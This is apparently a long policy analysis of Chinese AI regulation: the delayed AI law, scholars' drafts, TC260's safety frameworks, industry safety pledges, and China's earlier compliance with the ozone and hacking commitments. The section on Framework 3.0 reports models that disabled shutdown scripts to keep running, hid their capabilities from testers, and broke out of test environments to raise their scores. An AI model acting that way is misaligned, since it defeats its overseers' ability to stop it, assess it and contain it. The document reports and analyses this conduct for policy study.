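| Date | Plan | Entry on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council, annual | Draft AI Law | Named bill, in preparation |
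| September 2023 | Legislature, five-year | Legislation for AI's healthy development | Research project |
| 2024 | State Council, annual | Draft AI Law | Named bill, in preparation |
| 2024 | Legislature, annual | Legislation for AI's healthy development | Backup project |
| May 2025 | State Council, annual | "Advance" legislative work | General aim, no bill |
| May 2026 | State Council, annual | "Accelerate" comprehensive legislation | General aim, no bill |
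| May 2026 | Legislature, annual | Speed up research and drafting; review if circumstances allow | Backup project |

The State Council's plans list a bill due for submission with a number, a title and a named drafting ministry, but a bill in preparation with only a title. The AI law's status fell in 2025, and since then the plans have given it neither a title nor a drafter, so no ministry is publicly responsible for producing it. Officials nevertheless talk about the law more eagerly now.

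The legislature's five-year plan makes a similar distinction. It sorts projects into three categories in descending order of priority or readiness, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. The top two categories contain 130 projects. AI legislation is in the lowest, which is for research projects.

Being listed does not guarantee that a bill will progress. The State Council listed a telecommunications law as in preparation in both 2025 and 2026. A bill can also leave the list because it has moved on to the legislature, as the trademark bill had by 2026. The AI law had not got that far. In his March 2026 *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, the legislature's chairman, Zhao (2026), named about a dozen laws to "formulate" that year but promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. China Daily had reported almost the same promise a year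 earlier.

### Who has been drafting it

The most detailed public information about the drafting comes from the legislature's replies to delegates who proposed an AI law. NPC Observer's newsletter reported that at the end of 2023 State Council agencies were still doing preliminary research on subjects such as privacy and liability for harm (Changhao 2024, *January 2024*). A year later the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was leading the work and had written a "framework draft" (Changhao 2025, *February 2025*). *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao) found no meaningful news of the law in the replies for 2025.

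In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and for the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reports that He Rong also promised regulations on airspace management within the year, but gave no date for AI legislation.

The NDRC then became the most visible agency on the subject. On 31 July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, called for AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to the headline of IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), the NDRC would also speed up work on the AI Law, but the article contains no statement about the law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department, explicitly promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised laws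 on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, but gave no date for any of them.

### What the scholars' drafts would change

The ministries have not published their text, but academics have written several drafts of their own. These drafts have no official status, though they show which powers an AI law might transfer between agencies.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) wrote the best-known draft, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. Developers and providers would need a permit for anything on the list and would only have to file the rest. The office could take over model filing, which is the CAC's main source of power over AI companies, but companies might have to deal with one regulator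 instead of several.

A rival group that included the legal scholars Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun published its draft in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) notes that the draft pays special attention to "critical AI". According to the translator's summary of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the draft also sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases. The copyright clause would largely settle a question that the 2023 measures on generative AI left open.

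The newest draft came from Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) described it as protecting users while answering companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. The Zhejiang group was writing for companies that had been through model filing, which companies had little experience of when CASS proposed a new permit system three years earlier.

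In 2024, CASS revised its draft to reduce the liability of developers who release AI free of charge under open-source terms. The government has its own reasons to protect these developers, since the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for promoting open-source AI. Reducing their liability takes little power from any ministry, so it should be easier to agree on than creating a new regulator.

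A single regulator and a permit system would be much harder to agree on, partly because of the State Council's procedures. Its 2025 plan requires drafters to consult every department whose duties a bill affects. If the bill divides up duties or creates permits, the drafters also need the consent of the bodies in charge of government staffing and administrative approvals. The CASS proposals would trigger both requirements.

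### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature has passed one short provision on AI, the new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. It adopted the amendment in October 2025, and the article took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its first paragraph, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision, and promotes AI's use and healthy development. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of a commentary by the law professor Zou Xuegeng, includes the full paragraph.

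Every verb in that paragraph has "the state" as its subject. It does not require companies to pass a test, obtain a permit or meet a deadline, and it names no regulator and sets no penalty. Companies still have to follow the rest of the Cybersecurity Law and the departmental rules on AI.

The article may matter more to regulators. The CAC had based its AI rules on statutes that did not mention AI, and it can now cite one that calls for AI risk assessment and security supervision. Zou argues that the article puts into statute governance experience that was previously scattered across the CAC's rules. It does so for the general principle of balancing development and security, but the detailed duties are still only in the CAC's rules.

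The amendment was also politically easy because it gave the economic ministries and the security agencies something they each wanted without settling which of them would be in charge. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the draft as both supporting AI research and strengthening safety regulation.

### Courts and cities fill some of the gap

Judges must decide AI disputes even though the legislature has not passed an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on these disputes. *Beijing News*'s *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, a company's liability should match its ability to control the risk. For example, a chatbot provider need not predict and block every infringing answer, but it must act once the person harmed has notified it.

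Under the court's guidance, judges may also find a developer not liable if it released some code modules free under open-source terms and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. This gives some developers the kind of protection CASS had proposed, without new legislation. However, the guidance covers lawsuits and can't exempt anyone from the CAC's filing procedure.

Cities and provinces have begun writing AI laws too. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two in 2022. By October 2026 Jiangsu province and four cities had draft laws at first reading, Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had published drafts for comment, according to *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*.

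All the new local texts have "promotion" in their titles, but they also impose duties. Several require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output and prepare for emergencies. Jiangsu's draft would make providers explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health, finance and justice. Hangzhou's includes a chapter on open source and a clause against companies using AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of technologies whose risks are still unclear. Lawyers and local officials told *Liaowang* that the larger questions, including who is liable for AI and how to govern it across regions, still need national law.

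### Rivalry over who would lead

The theory of fragmented authoritarianism predicts a long delay in passing a national AI law. The law would settle who issues permits, who inspects companies and who imposes fines, and at least five agencies have a strong interest in the outcome: the CAC, MIIT, MOST, the NDRC and the Ministry of Justice, which coordinates legislation. MOST was last reported to be leading the drafting, although it has less regulatory power over AI companies than the CAC or MIIT.

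When each department legislates for its own area, risks that cross those areas can be left uncovered, according to the prosecutors' newspaper, *Procuratorial Daily* (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026). Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, proposed in a *Legal Daily* interview that an AI law set out clearly who decides which questions (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议*, 2026). The proposal implies that the present division of powers is not clear enough.

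But there is no public evidence of a ministry blocking the law. The rivalry between agencies is inferred from their interests and the lack of progress. Other technology laws also need many agencies to agree, and they can at least get a drafting team. In 2024, a committee of the legislature set up a team with 18 other agencies, including the CAC and MIIT, for a law to promote the digital economy. That law was also missing from the ones Zhao promised to formulate in 2026, which suggests that bringing the agencies together does not guarantee quick results.

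The leadership also has ways to end a deadlock. The 2025 plan instructs the Ministry of Justice to take major disagreements to a higher level so that they don't drag on. For urgent projects that the Party leadership considers important, the ministry can organise the drafting itself. Nobody seems to have used these powers for the AI law, which would need explaining if rivalry alone were holding it up.

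### Fear of slowing industry

Officials may also worry that a strict law would hold back Chinese AI companies. The best direct evidence comes from the Supreme People's Court's guidance. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, said the biggest dispute during drafting was whether the rules would obstruct technology and industry. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen presented the open-source exemption and the requirement to prove fault as ways of reassuring companies. A national law would raise the same worry more strongly, because it would be harder to change than court guidance.

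This explanation also fits the promotional wording of Article 20 and the titles of the local laws. It explains less well why the government has kept issuing binding rules, including the companion chatbot rule with its new fines. Officials who feared for industry could also have passed a lenient law instead of none. Shen argued that clear rules help companies grow, and many developers would welcome some rules, such as the copyright clause in the 2024 scholars' draft.

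### A preference for small rules

The explanation closest to the official line is that China is deliberately starting with narrow rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, argued in the *Legal Daily* interview that a comprehensive law written too early would contain only vague principles, because AI's uses differ so much. In Zhi's view, narrow rules can deal with problems as they appear, while court cases and local laws supply experience for a later national law. Zhi said the right time for that law depends on how well officials understand the technology, its uses in industry and the existing regulation.

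China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) contains excerpts of the interview in English. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include moving the rules on filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law "when appropriate". That would give statutory force to duties the CAC has already tested.

Official practice supports this account. The State Council's 2025 plan encourages local governments to write small, quick laws and describes exploration as one of their functions. Changhao reports that when delegates wanted a law on the low-altitude economy, agencies answered in 2025 that the industry was still changing and that they would use lower-ranking rules for urgent needs.

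However, Zhi's defence came after the State Council had stopped listing the law. The government announced a draft AI law in 2023, before it had finished the measures on generative AI, which would be odd if it had always intended to start with small rules. It more likely tried to write a general law, found this harder than expected and came to see the advantages of waiting. The phrase "when conditions are ripe" also appears so often in Chinese legislative documents that it can cover almost any reason for delay, including a dispute between ministries.

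### A decision to wait

At first sight, three and a half years without a bill is a clear win for the bargaining theory over central control.

The Party leadership approved the 2025 legislative plan that dropped the AI law. It may have been accepting a deadlock it couldn't resolve, or it may have decided that China didn't need the law yet. The legislature passed six new laws in 2025, including one on the private sector that the leadership wanted, so it was capable of acting. The delay is therefore stronger evidence that the leaders did not consider an AI law urgent than that ministries blocked one.

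The most useful evidence would be MOST's framework draft and the other ministries' comments on it. Objections to the articles on regulators and permits would suggest rivalry between the ministries. If they objected to costs and penalties instead, that would suggest worry about harming industry. If the ministries had few objections and the leaders still put the draft aside, a preference for small rules would be a much more convincing explanation.

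Those comments may never become public, but the eventual bill will provide some clues. A bill that tells "relevant departments" to act within their existing duties would suggest that nobody had settled who should lead. One that moved the filing and labelling rules into statute with few changes would support Zhi's account. Many subsidies and few duties would suggest that concern for industry had prevailed. The bill's treatment of severe AI risks, which the departmental rules barely cover, would also indicate how much cost the leadership is willing to impose on developers.

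### What the NDRC's role suggests

The NDRC's statements could mean that it has taken over the drafting from MOST. The NDRC already coordinates the AI+ programme, which the law would support. Similarly, the official who explained Hangzhou's draft to *Liaowang*, Dong Yulan, heads the AI office of the local development and reform commission. Dong emphasised leaving room for innovation as well as keeping a minimum level of safety.

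The evidence for a takeover is still weak. Wang's statement in November closely followed the wording of the State Council's May plan, so Wang may have been repeating an agreed position. The press conference was part of a series on the new five-year plan, which the NDRC would naturally present. The 2026 plan names the NDRC as a drafter of several other bills, such as an amendment to the Price Law, but not of an AI law.

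If the NDRC is in charge, the law will probably concentrate on data, computing power and the spread of AI, with fairly general safety duties. Such a law would be easier for the CAC to accept than the CASS draft, because the CAC could keep control of online content and model filing under its existing rules. The change in official wording since 2023, from an "AI Law" to legislation for AI's "healthy development", would fit such a law. But the legislature was already using the second phrase in September 2023, long before the NDRC became prominent on the subject.

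## Frameworks and voluntary pledges on severe AI risks

China's binding AI rules barely address severe risks such as loss of human control or AI assistance with weapons. The government deals with these mainly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, first published in September 2024 and has revised every September since. Companies have also made voluntary pledges, and a group of research institutes now represents China in international discussions of these risks.

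### Three versions in three years

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in Chinese and English. It wanted to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers, so it wrote the framework for foreign readers as well as Chinese ones.

The national computer emergency response centre issued the second version jointly with TC260, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research bodies and leading companies helped to draft it. The CAC guided the work on the third version. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the drafting institutions, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology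 support centre. Companies took part again, but the notice doesn't name them or mention MIIT.

| Subject | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | Also a governing principle | Also a description of models already resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| Weapons-related misuse | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Same dangers, with more on models' weapons knowledge | Biological risks; a separate section on AI and cyberattacks |
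| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | Separate category and an appendix on managing the risks |
| Open-weight models | Flaws can spread to products built on them | Growing concern about misuse | Others can remove the safeguards, and updates can't reach every copy |
| Thresholds | Register systems above an unspecified capability | Principles for grading risks | Grading by use, level of intelligence and scale |
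| Binding duties | None | None | None |

In its 2024 framework, TC260 described loss of control as a future possibility in which an AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. It listed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. A year later it added a fifth governing principle to the original four: AI applications should be trustworthy, and people should prevent loss of control.

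A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), based on industry reports, describes things that models have already done. Some kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and tests harder to trust. In the preface it also raises the possibility that self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control.

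The box names no model or company, and TC260 reports no tests of its own. But the committee, which a CAC deputy director chairs, has now endorsed the claim that models deceive their evaluators. That is a large change from May 2024, when it deleted the only sentence on severe risks from its chatbot standard.

The text on weapons has changed less. The first version already warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training sets. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, also finds that the CAC's latest framework recognises biological risks. The larger addition in 2026 concerns cyberattacks. TC260 warns that attackers can now give orders in ordinary language, that defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an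 agent may attack a system on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the misuse of open-weight models in the second version of TC260's framework. The third version covers the weaknesses of both open models and closed ones, whose safeguards outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a document that treated only open models as dangerous would have been awkward for them.

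The third version also covers risks beyond what "severe AI risks" usually means, such as foreign export controls that cut off chips and software.

### Duties, tests and thresholds

The first version of TC260's framework came closest to proposing a threshold for powerful models. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities had reached a certain level, but didn't specify the level. China still has no such register, since model filing depends on public release rather than capability.

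In the second version of its framework, TC260 rewrote its safety guidelines to cover each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In the third version, it tells developers to match their safeguards to a system's risk grade, which depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Such a grade could eventually support a legal duty, but companies can't currently fail it.

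Officials acknowledge that the tests are missing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that regular professional testing was urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an assessment system that combines companies' own tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes both officials but gives no pass mark, and Wang's list doesn't include tests for weapons knowledge or deception.

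The legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues that the framework still matters because regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). This is plausible because the chatbot standard gained force in much the same way, but nobody has shown that officials ask companies for a similar assessment of severe risks.

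The same uncertainty applies to the third version's "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models, which an interviewer for CCTV News highlighted. A guidance document can list forbidden conduct, but officials need another law or rule to punish it.

### The AIIA safety commitments

In December 2024 the AIIA, an industry alliance led in practice by CAICT, published its AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, covered the pledge as one of that winter's main developments.

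The signatories promised to:

- set up teams and procedures for managing safety risks
- test their models for safety, including by having people attack them deliberately
- protect training data and the systems that models run on
- be more open about how they manage safety
- support research on the safety of the most advanced AI

These are sensible promises, and most large AI companies would want to do much of this anyway. The pledge sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, and no penalty for breaking a promise. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Zhipu had already accepted a more demanding pledge, under which companies would define the risks they considered intolerable. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

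Nobody seems to have independently audited whether the 17 companies have kept their promises. The AIIA isn't well placed to do so, because it depends on the cooperation of the same companies and its leading institute belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry. The best available evidence is what the companies have chosen to publish.

### What developers disclose

Most Chinese developers have published very little about how they manage severe AI risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers, lists a published risk framework for each of the five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. All three had signed the AIIA pledge almost a year earlier.

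*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, similarly lists no mainland Chinese developers among the twelve with published policies on severe risks. Being outside the United States can't fully explain their absence, because the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

These comparisons count published documents, but a company can test for severe risks without publishing a policy. SCSP says that DeepSeek reportedly runs such tests but does not disclose the results. SCSP suggests that Chinese developers worry more about political content than about severe risks, because a content violation can threaten their business immediately. The filing system's focus on content reinforces that worry.

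State-backed institutes have disclosed more than companies have. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. When it tested leading models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Models have become far more capable since then, so the red-line result can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

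CAICT's safety benchmark covers subjects such as an AI's desire for power and hostility to humanity. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that the benchmark's May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up. All 15 models in the results did so more than 10% of the time. Scores for the more alarming subjects, if CAICT has them, would be much more useful to outsiders.

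Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes work by a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, that found most coding models poorly protected against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Some months later, TC260 described models evading shutdown, so Chinese official institutions may disagree about the risk or may have changed their minds quickly.

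Company behaviour began to change in 2026. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also offered to scan open-source software for bugs so maintainers could fix them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified the model once its weights were public.

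Z.ai's decision to delay releasing an open model is the best evidence that a Chinese developer will accept a competitive disadvantage to reduce a severe risk. Such a delay gives competitors time to catch up, and no Chinese rule required it. But Z.ai only postponed the release, and it judged for itself when the danger was low enough. Regulators may also have privately influenced the decision, since cyberattacks worry Chinese officials more than most other severe risks do.

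Other developers have taken similar steps. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for October 2026, ByteDance has created a new safety department, and Kimi, the model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has new limits on offensive hacking.

Concordia AI also tests advanced models itself. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Its monitoring includes models from outside China, so these trends apply to the industry as a whole. They suggest that the 2024 pledge covers a much more dangerous technology than its signatories had in mind.

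### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models and advise on their risks. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its Chinese name uses "research network" instead of "association" and puts "development" before "safety".

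*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and faces substantial challenges at home. CnAISDA can't order a company to hand over a model, delay a launch or fix a problem. Members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can run tests, but they could already do that before they joined.

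CnAISDA is therefore more useful to foreign governments for discussing how to test models than for negotiating what Chinese companies will do. Its members may be able to persuade the CAC or MIIT, as CAICT has done on earlier rules. But even if a foreign scientist and CnAISDA agree on a test, one of those agencies would still have to make anyone run it.

Its role abroad may also be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China has promoted, would displace it. A year later, in the principles of the third framework, TC260 singled out that organisation as a platform for cooperation.

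### The *Qiushi* essay and the leadership's attention

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

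The essay matters because Party editors decide what *Qiushi* prints. Officials who want stricter rules can now cite it, and their colleagues will find it harder to dismiss loss of control as a foreign or fictional worry. There are other signs that top leaders are interested. Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, and SCSP reports that during a visit to Washington in September he said AI must stay under human control.

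However, an essay in *Qiushi* is not an instruction to a ministry, and it doesn't show whether the Politburo has discussed a rule on severe risks or what trade-offs it would accept. The essay was about global governance, and a warning about shared danger supports China's case for international cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi was making that case the same month. The CAC's head wrote about online content in the same journal in December.

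Other statements by senior officials also give severe risks lower priority. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. According to SCSP, Chen began with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering".

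An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought severe risks had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not yet made up their minds about them. The *Qiushi* essay is further evidence that these risks have risen on the agenda, but much weaker evidence that officials have made up their minds.

### Early drafts or substitutes

The AIIA's earlier committee began work on recommendation algorithms about two and a half years before the CAC published a draft rule on them. At the same pace, a draft rule following the safety commitments of December 2024 would appear around mid-2027, so the lack of one today is only weak evidence that none will follow.

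There are better reasons to doubt that the pattern will repeat. In 2019 the CAC sought the AIIA's help with a problem it had already decided to solve. No agency is clearly responsible for severe risks, and no Chinese company has had a public disaster that would force an agency to take responsibility for them.

TC260's record also points towards substitution. SESEC had expected new Chinese standards to largely follow the framework, but the final chatbot standard of April 2025 left out severe risks. A later TC260 guide on responding to AI emergencies barely mentions them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

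So far, the framework and the pledge have mostly taken the place of binding duties. They let officials show foreign governments that China takes severe risks seriously, and they place almost no burden on developers.

AI agents are the most likely exception. Geopolitechs notes that the guidance on agents that three ministries issued in May 2026 emphasizes human oversight, limits on what an agent may decide, and records of what it has done. TC260 then wrote an appendix on managing agent risks. The ministries' guidance isn't binding either, but the subject has moved from a standards committee to the agencies that write rules. If an agent emptied someone's bank account, the CAC and the police would also have an identifiable victim and a familiar kind of case.

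A binding rule on open-weight models would be much harder to agree on. The State Council wants more open-source AI, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have built their international reputations on it. The CAC also can't apply its usual checks and corrections to copies that people have already downloaded. An effective rule would have to give someone the power to stop a release, which the framework doesn't do.

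## How China kept earlier commitments on ozone, hacking and fentanyl

China has made few promises on severe AI risks whose violation anyone could detect. Its record on other subjects is more informative, especially where keeping a promise meant controlling companies and local officials. A credible commitment requires the will to comply, the capacity to do so and a way for others to observe compliance. China's promises on an ozone-destroying gas, commercial hacking and fentanyl are old enough to show which of these failed.

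### How scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Most of the remaining CFC-11 was in insulating foam, which leaks it slowly. With no new supply, the leaks should have shrunk and the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen a little faster each year.

But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used measurements from stations far from any factory and found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. In autumn, air that reached the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii with extra CFC-11 began to carry more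 of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits heavily. Wind models traced this air to eastern Asia.

From these measurements, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000. They cautioned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Old foam was an unlikely cause, because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

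Weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, identified likely users after covertly buying and testing chemicals from Chinese suppliers. It found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make rigid foam. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) recounts the EIA's explanation that China had tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and begun phasing out a legal substitute in 2013. The substitute became more expensive, so some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. The EIA put China's emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, close to the whole global increase.

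The atmospheric evidence linked a smaller share of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to China. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues put that share at 40% to 60%, according to *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025). There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

### The crackdown on CFC-11

China was defensive at first. Yang, who attended the July 2018 treaty meeting, reports that the Chinese delegation condemned the "baseless accusations" of the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA). According to the EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London later wrote that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the 19 companies the group had named, and that six were still under investigation. By November China was telling the other parties to the treaty that its own monitoring system was "extremely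 weak".

UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces the Chinese government's own account, gives the results of two national inspection drives by the environment ministry. In autumn 2018 inspectors visited 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. The next summer they visited another 656 in 11 provinces and sent samples from 37 for laboratory tests. They also closed three hidden factories, one behind a seafood workshop, and seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11.

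The ministry then turned to carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Sixteen Chinese companies generated this chemical as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all 16 and ordered the companies to install equipment that continuously measured their output. Watching 16 large plants was much easier than searching for small factories in the countryside.

Emissions from eastern China fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019, slightly less than before the illegal production began. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

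How much the crackdown contributed to this is less certain. The 43 tonnes seized at the hidden factories are a tiny fraction of the thousands of tonnes emitted each year. Cooling Post reports that a single foam-chemical company, Minghe, had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes, so inspectors evidently missed most of the producers. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride in eastern China also began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that some production stopped in 2017 or early 2018. Some producers may have closed before the scandal broke, and others when they saw inspectors coming.

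Liu and colleagues dispute how much illegal production there was. They calculate that old products alone could have released 43,000 tonnes a year worldwide in 2014–2018, and at most 56,000. Atmospheric measurements gave about 69,000. If they are right, earlier studies overestimated the illegal production. But their account does not easily explain why emissions from eastern China then fell by two-thirds, because inspections do not reduce leaks from old foam.

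### Which part failed on CFC-11

The first failure was in officials' capacity to monitor the foam industry. Yang explains that China had concentrated legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which officials inspected often and held to quotas. But the foam industry consisted of many small firms, and officials had no routine way to test their chemicals. Factory owners told the EIA that inspections were rare and evidence was easy to hide, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

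Officials were partly aware of the problem. Between 2010 and mid-2018 they dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes, according to Chinese figures in China Daily. They seem to have treated these as isolated crimes, and they had no data of their own suggesting a wider problem. This fits the implementation-gap explanation well, except that there is little sign that local officials knowingly protected the foam makers.

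Beijing was willing to act once the evidence was public. It had little reason to protect small companies that were embarrassing it abroad, and the ozone treaty's fund had paid China more than any other country to give up these chemicals. Monitoring did detect the rise in emissions, but slowly, since the rise began around 2013 and scientists published it in 2018.

China's record since then is mixed. It raised its penalties in 2024. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used measurements from three stations inside China to show that emissions of CFC-12, a related banned gas, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) found that eastern China emitted substantially more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Kigali Amendment brought under the ozone treaty, than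 was reported for 2020 to 2022. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* puts eastern China's share of global HFC-23 emissions at 40%.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not ordinary spying on governments and armies. The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, according to the office of US Representative Ted Lieu.

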